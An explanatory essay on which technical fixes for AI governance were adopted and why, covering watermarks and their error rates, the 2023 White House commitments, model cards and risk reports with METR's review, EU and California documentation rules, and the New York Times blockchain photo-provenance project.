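# Which technical fixes for AI governance were adopted, and why

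## What counts as a technical fix, and what counts as adoption

A technical fix for AI governance is a tool, format, signal or measurement proposed to solve a problem that would otherwise need rules, trust or inspection. Since about 2018, researchers, companies and governments have proposed many, including short documents that describe a model's weaknesses, hidden marks in generated pictures, signed records of where a photograph came from, and checks on where an exported chip is running. Some are now part of widely used products, while others never got further than the paper that proposed them.

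OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, developed a text watermark well before it put one into use. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company wrote that it had developed a watermark, a detectable pattern in a model's word choices, and was still considering it, but it did not release it then. On 5 October 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI announced a text watermark in response to the EU AI Act. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that eligible ChatGPT users in the EU get the mark by default, business customers using OpenAI's programming interface have to switch it on, and only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector. Whether OpenAI has adopted text watermarking, as distinct from whether the watermark works, therefore depends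 on which users one counts.

Five governance problems have attracted most of the fixes.

- A business that builds on someone else's model, or a regulator that has to judge it, often cannot tell what the model does badly until it fails in use.
- Anyone can generate a convincing picture, voice or video of something that never happened.
- A developer can train a very capable model in a private data centre without any government knowing.
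- Smugglers move advanced AI chips into countries to which the United States restricts their export.
- Developers train models on text, pictures and music from the web, mostly without asking the people who made them.

### Weinberg's technological fix

The idea of a technological fix is much older than AI governance. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) traces the phrase to Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and to letters he wrote in 1965 after the Watts riots in Los Angeles. Weinberg had noticed that riots seemed to come in the hottest part of the year, so he suggested air-conditioning some 150,000 slum dwellings for about $40 million. This might hold off further riots long enough for deeper social changes to take effect. He admitted that the proposal could sound cynical.

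In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that a social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that harm society, and that solving it means persuading them to behave differently. Solving an engineering problem takes far fewer decisions. He therefore thought it worth looking for inventions that could remove a social problem, or make it manageable, without anyone having to change their attitudes. His clearest example was the intrauterine device, which requires motivation only once, whereas the pill requires it every day. Another, taken from the car-safety campaigner Ralph Nader, was that building safer cars is quicker, and probably more reliable, than teaching everyone to drive carefully.

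Technical fixes are attractive for AI governance because teaching a few billion people to doubt what they see is close to hopeless, while getting a dozen companies to mark what their models generate looks like an engineering task.

The standard objection to a technical fix is that it can displace a harder political choice. Air conditioners would have done nothing about the policing, racism and poverty that angered people in Watts, but a government that had paid for 150,000 of them might well have thought it had dealt with the problem. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) collects several versions of this objection. The philosopher Arne Naess argued that fixes favour the status quo because they rest on a narrow framing of the problem that takes present arrangements for granted. Alan Drengson, another philosopher, thought short-term fixes could hide the real source of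 a problem. Similarly, if a website can publish a machine-readable notice telling AI developers not to train on its pages, a legislature can put off deciding whether developers should need permission.

Weinberg conceded a good deal of this. He wrote that technological solutions tend to be "incomplete and metastable, to replace one social problem with another", and that they mostly gain time. But when the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer called his ideas simplistic in the 1970s, he answered that social reforms also have unforeseen side effects and have historically gone further wrong. His reply seems fair, though limited. The alternative to a mediocre fix is sometimes a wise law and sometimes nothing. The charge that fixes displace laws is also hard to prove, because it requires showing that a law would have passed without the fix.

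More important for adoption, Weinberg also accepted his critics' point that putting a fix into effect takes "a positive social action". Richard Meier, a chemist turned urban planner, used that point to criticise Weinberg's grandest scheme, a set of vast nuclear plants that would desalinate seawater and power farms and factories around them. Johnston reports that Meier thought earlier complexes of this kind had failed dismally because their planners neglected laws, customs, education and management. The Johnson administration never took up the scheme. Much smaller inventions also depend on other people. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that a record attached to a picture can inform the viewer only if platforms and everyone else who handles the file help to keep it there.

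### Six steps of adoption

"Adopted" can mean anything from announced in a blog post to enforced with fines, so the table divides adoption into six steps. It applies them to a hypothetical fix called the "mail tag". This is a line of code that AI writing assistants add to each email they compose, so that the recipient's mail program can show a warning. It is meant to protect people from AI-written scams.

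| Step | What has happened | The invented mail tag |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Someone has published the idea or design | Year 1: a university group publishes the format |
| Piloted | A company or agency has tried it with a limited group | Year 2: one company tests it on 5,000 accounts |
| Shipped | A company has put it into a product that ordinary customers use | Year 3: the same company turns it on for everyone |
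| Widespread | Most of the large companies in the market use it | Year 5: nine of the ten largest assistants add the tag |
| Required by law | A legal duty to use it is in force | Year 6: a statute makes the tag compulsory |
| Enforced | An authority has acted against someone who broke the duty | Not reached |

Scammers avoid the tag in Year 5, despite its apparent success. Instead of the ten largest assistants, they use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change, and they delete the code that adds the tag. Suppose 90% of all AI-written email carries the tag but only 2% of AI-written scams do. The tag is then widespread but ineffective, and it may do harm, since people will start to trust mail that arrives without a warning. The Year 6 statute changes little because it assigns enforcement to an agency with no staff for the task, and the agency has not opened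 a case two years later.

Fixes do not always go through these steps in order. A legislature can require something that no company has shipped, and a fix can be law in one country while it is still a pilot in another. The technical fix is also separate from the legal duty. When a government orders developers to report large training runs, the technical fix is counting the computation used in training, and the order to report is an ordinary rule that relies on that count.

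A fix can also be adopted in a "weakened" form, meaning that the version in use has a narrower scope, a later date or a lighter duty than the one first proposed. Comparing the two texts shows whether this has happened. Suppose the university group wanted the tag on every AI-written message from Year 3, with a warning that mail programs had to display. The statute covers only advertising mail, starts in Year 6, and has mail programs store the tag without showing it. It is weaker on all three counts, although a newspaper could truthfully report that the mail tag had become law. This method works only if the first proposal is precise, and a promise of "robust safeguards" by "responsible" companies is too vague to compare with a later text.

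### Hashes, signatures and error rates

Many of the fixes rest on the same few tools.

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single pixel of an image gives a completely different one, and there is no known practical way to make a second file that matches a given string. Someone who stores a photograph's hash can therefore check later whether a copy is identical to the file they hashed, but they can't use the hash to tell whether the photograph was misleading to begin with.

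A digital signature links a file to a named signer. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the secret key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. The check cannot show whether the signer told the truth or whether a thief used the key.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date and the camera model. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is the industry body behind the main standard for recording a file's origin, which OpenAI describes as combining metadata with cryptographic signatures. Metadata is easy to remove. A watermark is embedded in the content itself, in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words, so it can survive copying that strips metadata. OpenAI says that compression,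 cropping, noise and format conversion, among other things, degrade its own watermarks, and it warns users that a file with no detectable signal may still have come from its models.

Signed metadata and watermarks also fail in different ways. A valid signature does not appear in a file by chance, which is why OpenAI wrote in 2024 that signed metadata has no false positives. A watermark detector is statistical, so it will sometimes flag unmarked content. Its false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items it flags, and its detection rate is the share of marked items it flags.

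A low false-positive rate is less reassuring than it sounds. Write *f* for the false-positive rate, *d* for the detection rate and *p* for the share of all items that really carry the mark. The share of flags that are wrong is then

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*).

Rijo reports a target false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of about 80% for OpenAI's 2026 detector on short psychology passages. If those rates applied to 10,000 student essays, the share of flags that were wrong would depend on how many essays carried the watermark. If 1,000 did, the detector would flag 800 of them and 90 essays without it, so about one flag in ten would be wrong. If only 100 did, it would flag 80 of them and 99 without it, so more than half of the flags would be wrong.

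### The White House commitments of 2023

The first big attempt to get several of these fixes adopted together was a set of eight voluntary commitments, which President Biden announced on 21 July 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them. The companies promised to develop "robust technical mechanisms" for telling users when content is AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system", and to report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for. They also promised to do security testing before release, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), share information, give outsiders a way to report flaws, research social risks and work on large social problems. Eight more companies signed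 in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The first round of promises, in July, applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, while the second, in September, applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The change widened the duty for a company well behind the leaders, because its next model might beat its last one without coming near the frontier. Comparing texts can therefore reveal strengthening as well as weakening. Neither version covered models the companies had already released.

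Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the sixteen signatories did after signing. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which made 480 scores, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A zero meant that the team had found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that a company had done nothing, especially as only the reporting commitment required companies to publish.

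Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the promises better. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which the market rewards anyway, but only five reported safety evaluations. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% or 23% depending on how the data company Palantir is counted. The paper gives Palantir zero in one passage and full marks in a table. The White House had not set up a mechanism to monitor compliance, and we cannot tell from public documents how much the companies would have done without the promises.

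Watermarking and provenance got the highest score, 92%. Much of that is an artefact of the indicators, which follow the commitments' detailed wording and cover only sound and images. Half of the companies made no models that produce either, so they passed by default. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%, the best result for any commitment. But the scoring recorded only whether companies had put a mark or record in place, not whether it survived an upload to a social network. The indicators also did not cover text, and OpenAI scored 100% on watermarking while its text watermark remained unreleased.

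## Model cards

A model card is a short document, published with an AI model, that states what the model is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to failures that came to light only after companies had put models into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could not have known this beforehand, because models came with little or no information about their errors.

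An average can hide such a failure completely. Suppose a company sells a model that uses photographs to pick out moles a doctor should examine. The company tests it on 1,000 photographs and advertises 95% accuracy.

| Test photographs | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 900 | 875 | 97.2% |
| Darker skin | 100 | 75 | 75.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

The 95% accuracy figure is correct, but only a tenth of the moles in the test are on darker skin, so errors on them barely change the average. Suppose 40 of the 100 moles on darker skin need a doctor, and the model misses 20 of them and wrongly flags 5 of the 60 harmless ones. Its accuracy on darker skin is then 75%, but splitting the errors by type shows that it misses half of the moles that need a doctor. A clinic that knew this could refuse to use the model on darker skin, or buy another one.

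Mitchell and colleagues proposed a card of one or two pages with nine sections. The right-hand column shows those sections filled in for the mole model.

| Section | What the developer states | Mole model |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, version, licence, contact | Version 2, a neural network |
| Intended use | Uses, users and uses to avoid | Helps nurses decide whom to refer; not for diagnosis |
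| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may change performance | Skin tone, age, camera, lighting |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and why the developer chose them | Accuracy; share of dangerous moles missed |
| Evaluation data | The test set and the reason for using it | 1,000 photographs from two clinics |
| Training data | The same for the training set, where the developer can share it | Mostly lighter skin |
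| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | 97.2% on lighter skin, 75% on darker |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to life, precautions | A missed mole can kill |
| Caveats and recommendations | What remains untested | Too few photographs of darker skin |

The main requirement was that developers give "disaggregated" results in the quantitative analyses, with separate figures for each relevant group and for combinations such as older women, ideally with confidence intervals. The intervals matter here because, with only 100 photographs, the true figure behind the 75% could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 83%.

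The paper included two sample cards. One covered a detector of smiling faces, which was wrong unusually often when it classified older men as smiling. The other covered a Google tool that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did much better. The smile card could not report results by skin type, the factor that Buolamwini's work had made famous, because the test set had no labels for it, which showed how hard the demand would be to meet. Mitchell and colleagues warned that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading ones.

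### Cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download, did more than any other organisation to spread the format. Mitchell later moved there. The site displays a text file from each model's folder on the model's page as its card, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Hugging Face's template has sections for bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave them out.

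On 1 October 2022, 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models (42.8%) had a card, according to *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so most models without a card were rarely downloaded. Developers filled in the training section most often, on 74.3% of cards. Only 17.4% of cards had a section on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact, and automatic tools had written most of the environmental sections. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation, but across the site the share of cards with these sections was falling. Developers who gave test results tended to give one figure for the whole test set.

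Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a card increases a model's downloads. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote cards for 42 well-used models that had either no card or one of at most 100 words, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart in November 2022, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. It made the same comparison for 92 similar models whose pages it didn't change. The estimated effect of a card is the change in the first group minus the change in the second, which cancels out any site-wide rise or fall.

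Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29%, with a confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%, while the comparison group did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group, so the larger batch showed no effect. The team suggested that Thanksgiving may have depressed the earlier batch's result, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads, so it does not explain the difference well. The abstract of the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), does not mention the experiment. Downloads measure popularity, and nobody checked whether people who read the new cards used the models more safely.

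Other counts of coverage vary with the date and the models included. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found documentation for 21,902 models on Hugging Face, or 39.62%. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) reported that a little over 31% of models had no card by March 2025. Coverage is nearly complete among popular models. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models.

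The cards themselves have not improved to match. Three quarters of the 500 models had a safety-specific field, but developers often filled it with a general warning that the model may generate harmful content, without saying how they had tested for this or what they had found. How much was written about safety and governance varied by developer, with Meta and Google writing more and Alibaba's Qwen team writing less. Popularity did not predict the amount, so demand from users has evidently not forced the developers who write less to improve.

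*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered all 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. It used software that extracts documentation into standard fields. On average, the software could complete 19.5% of the model card fields, and it completed no more than 50% for any model. The software may miss some of what developers write in free text, so the true figure could be higher, but model cards would probably still be mostly incomplete.

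Model cards can have serious omissions. The Aspen Institute's *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (2024) describes a model trained on images from LAION, a public collection in which a 2023 study had found child sexual abuse material. Users downloaded the model more than a million times in September 2024. Its card included a warning that the collection was "uncurated" but no mention of the abuse material or the study.

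### System cards and risk reports

The 2019 format suits a model built for one task, but a chatbot performs thousands, so a single accuracy figure for it would mean little, with or without a breakdown by group. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the template predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations, such as tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The large laboratories therefore moved to system cards, which are longer reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies often call these documents model cards too.

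Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since added periodic risk reports that assess how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. The second, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A buyer can compare two-page cards side by side, but comparing several reports of this length would take substantial research. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a common record that outsiders compile from leaderboards, papers and company posts to make models comparable again. The record already covers 5,816 models and 101,843 test results, and it marks where documentation is missing or scores are not comparable.

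Longer reports contain information that a short card would leave out. In August Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It also raised its estimate of one chemical and biological risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

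Companies also decided whether and when to publish model cards. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and released a short model card about three weeks later, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to report publicly on its major models. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told the news site TechCrunch that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. A card published weeks after launch is not much use to a customer who has to choose a model at launch.

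Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure that scores large developers on whether they disclose each of 100 facts. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues found an average score of 37 for ten companies in October 2023. Six months later the average was 58. Much of the rise came from the researchers' new practice of asking companies to submit reports, in which some disclosed information they had not made public before. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average fell to 40, and companies were least open about training data and training computation.

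Part of the fall also comes from changes in method. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the researchers changed the original indicators for the first time in 2025, adding questions about data acquisition, usage and monitoring. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Those three alone cannot account for the drop, because even if each had scored zero, the other ten companies would have averaged 52, still below the 2024 average. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Companies certainly disclose little of what the Index now covers, but it is harder to say how much less open they became between 2024 and 2025. Scores also varied widely between companies. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters, around 75, 35 and 15.

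### METR's check of a risk report

Few outsiders can compare what a company writes about its models with what it knows. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could do so in autumn 2026, when Anthropic gave it the private version of the August risk report and other internal data.

One section of the report assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below two,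 and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a stock-market filing the same week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra compared METR's findings with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed that threshold.

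The numbers in the public and private versions differed little, and the public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate. But a reader of the public version could not tell that Anthropic might already have passed the threshold, and conveying this is the main purpose of such a report. METR's own findings are also hard to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that the details could help competitors. The public therefore still had to take the result on trust, though trusting METR is probably better than trusting Anthropic, since METR has less reason to play the result down.

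METR had less material for other reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve companies' safety policies and found that none promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

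### Documentation duties in the EU and California

Since 2024, lawmakers have adopted a modified version of the idea. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and the EU's July 2025 code of practice includes a Model Documentation Form, in which signatories record a model's design, intended uses, training process, data sources, computation and energy use. The form is mainly for officials, who receive their part on request, and for businesses that build on the model, which receive the information they need. Providers do not have to publish it. The duty is therefore weaker than the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues, who also wanted to inform the people a model affects. However, the Act makes the duty much stronger by providing for fines, which the European Commission could impose from August 2026 under the original timetable.

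California chose to require publication. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier safety bill, used the Transparency Index to show how little companies disclosed, and argued for more openness about risks and safeguards. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect in January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, which the law defines by training computation. The report covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Companies can put all this in a system card or model card, so the law largely made an existing practice mandatory. It also prohibits materially false or misleading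 statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would be hard to challenge under such a rule.

### What happened to results by group

Neither the EU form nor SB 53 requires developers to report how well a model works for different groups of people. The form has a field for measures against bias in the training data, but this covers methods, not results. Chae and colleagues found words connected with harmful bias in the documentation of 183 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, but documentation can mention bias without reporting error rates. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported scores on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves the answer open. These scores are useful, but they do not show whether, for example, a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write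 in a regional dialect.

The demand has survived best in the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Providers must include in the technical documentation a system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom they intend it to be used, which is very close to what Mitchell and colleagues asked for. The rules cover systems with a defined task, for which error rates by group are easiest to measure. In November 2025, before the rules had begun to apply, the Commission proposed postponing them.

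Model cards are widespread, and partly required by law, but have been much less effective at their original purpose. There is a good case that they succeeded as a norm. In 2018 nobody expected a model to come with a document, but by 2025 OpenAI had to explain why GPT-4.1 lacked one, and California could base a statute on what companies already did. The norm also led companies to disclose things that no law then required, such as the eleven-month classifier gap. For most models on Hugging Face, though, the case that cards became a formality seems stronger to me, because developers fill in the parts that help people run the model and skip the parts that might discourage them from using it.

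Who reads the documents may explain much of this. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling mainly to other businesses are considerably more open than the rest, and score about five times as many points for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers can ask for documentation and buy from another company if they don't get it. Patients in the mole example have no such leverage because the clinic chooses the model and they may never learn that it used one.

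## Blockchain records for news photographs

A news agency usually knows who took a photograph, where and when, and stores these details in the file as metadata, but they rarely reach someone who sees the picture on a social network. Ivancsics and Ghosh, two Columbia University students who worked on the project described below, gave examples of genuine photographs shared with false captions. People passed off a photograph of Pakistani refugees in Greece as a crowd at the southern border of the United States, and a picture of an Indian landfill as rubbish that climate protesters had left behind.

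In July 2019 the research and development team of the New York Times launched the News Provenance Project to show readers these details. It began by testing whether a blockchain could store them.

### What a blockchain adds to a database

A blockchain is a log that several parties maintain together, each with its own copy. They add entries in blocks, and each block contains the hash of the one before it. Suppose three newspapers share a log of photographs, with one entry per block and hashes shortened to three characters.

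| Block | Entry | Hash of previous block | Hash of this block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photograph of a flood, 3 May 2012 | None | 4c9 |
| 2 | An editor crops it | 4c9 | b20 |
| 3 | Newspaper A publishes it | b20 | 7e5 |

If Newspaper A later changes 2012 to 2019, the hash of block 1 no longer matches the 4c9 recorded in block 2. Newspaper A could recalculate all the later hashes in its own copy, but Newspapers B and C would still have copies ending in 7e5. In an ordinary database, the administrator can alter an old entry without outsiders noticing. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blockchain in Journalism* presents this difference as the technology's main attraction, since people who use a closed system have to trust the one body that runs it.

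A blockchain cannot verify that the first entry was true. If the photographer's camera had the wrong date, all three newspapers would hold identical, tamper-resistant copies of the wrong date. The log also does not connect a picture on someone's phone with the right entry, which turned out to be a serious problem.

### The prototype

The Times built the prototype with IBM and chose Hyperledger Fabric, a "permissioned" blockchain that admits only approved members, unlike public blockchains such as Bitcoin's, which anyone can join. The team explained in the launch announcement that updates would add to a file's record without replacing earlier entries, so that the sequence of changes would form its provenance (excerpted in Price, 2019, *The New York Times Introduces the "News Provenance Project"*).

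Ledger Insights and the two students describe how it worked.

1. **Capture.** The original photograph's metadata goes onto the ledger, including the time, the place, the caption and the people shown.
2. **Editing.** When someone changes the metadata, for example by adding the event to which the picture relates, the network checks that they have permission. It then records the change and who made it.
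3. **Publication.** Each news organisation that uses the picture adds a "Publishing Record", which only that publisher can edit. All of these link to the original entry, so a reader can follow the picture from one publication to the next.
4. **Display.** A social network retrieves the record and shows part of it beside the picture.

IBM's engineers loaded metadata from two publishers, but the member newsrooms and the social network were simulated. In the mock feed, a user shares a photograph of a fire and writes that it is happening now. A panel beside the picture shows that it is seven years old. A click brings up a longer caption, credits, other photographs of the same event and the picture's history.

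The Times team also built a browser extension, in case the real social networks refused to join. It had to work on Twitter, which removed all metadata from photographs, so it identified them by a "perceptual" hash. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash is supposed to be similar for similar pictures. The extension allowed for small differences because Twitter shrank the pictures, but Ivancsics and Ghosh found that even slight modifications could change a picture's hash too much for the extension to find a match. They tried adding image-recognition software that tagged each picture with words such as "desk" and "chair", but it gave the same picture different tags at different resolutions, so they went back to using the hash alone. A blockchain doesn't solve this problem, because a program has to find the right record before the record is useful.

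### What readers wanted to know

Nieman Lab's *Here's how The New York Times tested blockchain* (2020) reports that the team interviewed 34 people in three rounds. The team asked 15 people how they decided whether to trust news photographs, tried several designs on seven others, and tested a single design on the last 12. A study this small can show what confuses readers but not how common that confusion is.

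People tended to accept almost any image at first glance. When they did doubt a post, they usually reacted to the slant of its caption or headline rather than to signs of editing. According to the Times's own account, excerpted in beSpacific's *How Do People Decide Whether to Trust a Photo on Social Media?*, words like "shocking" made some of them sceptical at once. A checkmark was not enough to convince them. They preferred the label "sourced", which let them follow up the information, to "verified", which meant relying on someone else's endorsement. Seeing several photographs of an event did more to persuade them that it had happened than seeing one photograph's editing history.

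Ivancsics and Ghosh write that people found a timeline of a picture's appearances among the most useful clues, so IBM added the Publishing Record, the feature that made most use of the ledger. But people who saw the finished feed were less interested in that history than in other headlines, captions and links about the event. They wanted to know more about the story, and few were trying to find out whether the photograph was real.

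Concurrent Media's *The Real News on Blockchain* reports that terms such as "immutability" and "encrypted database" made little impression. According to Ivancsics and Ghosh, some people became confused or distrustful when they learned that a "blockchain network" had authenticated the details, because they associated the technology with gambling and dark money. The team removed the word from the display. It had concluded that the core of the project "was not a blockchain network, but trust". Marc Lavallee, who ran the Times's research and development team, told Nieman Lab that even a perfect technical solution would fail if it didn't matter to people.

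### From the ledger to signed files

In January 2020 the Times announced that the project would move "from exploration to execution". That June the product manager Pooja Reddy published the technical results. The Block's *New York Times publishes details about its blockchain prototype project* (2020) quotes her as writing that the prototype had helped users make informed judgements, but that there was "a long way to go". By July, Reddy was describing the blockchain as one of several approaches the team had explored (*Could We Fight Misinformation With Blockchain Technology?*, 2020).

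The Times does not seem to have announced that the project was over or that it had rejected blockchains. In 2021 its research team presented a different prototype, based on signed metadata. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *New York Times R&D Team Launches a Pragmatic Use Case* describes it as "building off" the News Provenance Project. The photographer Niko Koppel took a picture with a test device that signed the file at capture. The team edited it in an unreleased version of Photoshop and published it through a content management system, and the file carried its own record throughout. The new prototype retained the earlier project's sequence of capture, editing and publication, along with its panel of details beside the picture.

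The same team did the work, and team member Scott Lowenstein spoke for it in the announcement. The Times had also founded the Content Authenticity Initiative with Adobe and Twitter, and the News Provenance Project was already working with the initiative in January 2020. Signed metadata was therefore being developed alongside the blockchain, not sought later as a replacement. The C2PA standard for Content Credentials, the signed record of a file's origin, has since taken over the project's purpose.

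The first of three plausible explanations for the change is that too many organisations had to join. The project's leader, Sasha Koren, wrote that camera makers would have to help photographers set the time and place exactly, every publisher would have to handle metadata in the same way, and all platforms would have to display it consistently. Signed metadata faces most of these obstacles too, since platforms can also strip or hide a signed record. But signatures are easier to start with, because one newspaper can sign its photographs and anyone with the right software can check them, while a shared ledger needs several members to offer more than an ordinary database.

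Another explanation is that signatures provided most of the benefit. Nobody at the Times appears to have said this publicly, but it is the most convincing of the three. Udit (2026), in *Who took this photo?*, points out that signed metadata travels with the picture and needs no separate database. The ledger also protects against a member rewriting old entries, but a newspaper that wanted to lie about its own photographs could do so in the first entry. The people who miscaptioned the refugees in Greece did not need to alter any records. Reddy mentioned one advantage the ledger had over signed metadata, which was that it kept a photograph's history apart from the file, so a platform that stripped the metadata could not destroy that history. An ordinary database has the same advantage, and the same trouble matching pictures to entries.

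The remaining explanation, that readers gained nothing, is true only of the ledger itself, because the panel would have looked the same with any database behind it. But Reddy reported that the prototype helped readers. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng et al., 2023) supports her with a larger experiment, in which 595 social media users had access to provenance information in a simulated feed. The information often lowered their trust in deceptive media.

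### Archives of evidence

Starling Lab, which Stanford and the University of Southern California launched, has continued to use blockchains. The lab says one of its early projects with the news agency Reuters stored captions and photographers' names on Hyperledger Fabric and the pictures on Filecoin, a decentralised storage network.

Simon's *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire* describes a later pilot that combined ledgers with signatures. In spring 2023, Violeta Santos Moura photographed the war in eastern Ukraine with a prototype Canon camera that signed each picture as she took it. Starling registered the originals on several public blockchains, including Bitcoin's, and recorded the editors' changes on another, Hedera. For safety reasons, the partners published only two of the photographs and their records.

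During the pilot, the newsroom's software altered every file on upload, which broke the signed record, and a public tool for Hedera stopped working without warning. Built-in signing, one part of the pilot, had reached ordinary customers by 2025 in cameras or phones sold by Sony, Leica and Google.

Starling has a better reason than a newspaper to use a blockchain, because a court that examines its evidence years later may not want to rely on Starling, or on any government, as the only keeper of the records. In Decential's *Starling Lab's Mission to Authenticate Our Digital World*, the lab's Adam Rose explains that many posts showing bombed Ukrainian schools were on Telegram and might disappear. Starling therefore records the web pages, hashes and signs the data, and registers it on several blockchains. A hash on a public blockchain shows that the file existed by a certain date and has not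 changed since.

Even this requires only a dated public record that neither side controls. As Poynter notes, early researchers published hashes in classified advertisements. A blockchain is more convenient, and Starling can record its entries on several blockchains in case one fails. The file itself still has to be stored somewhere, because nobody can reconstruct a photograph from its hash.

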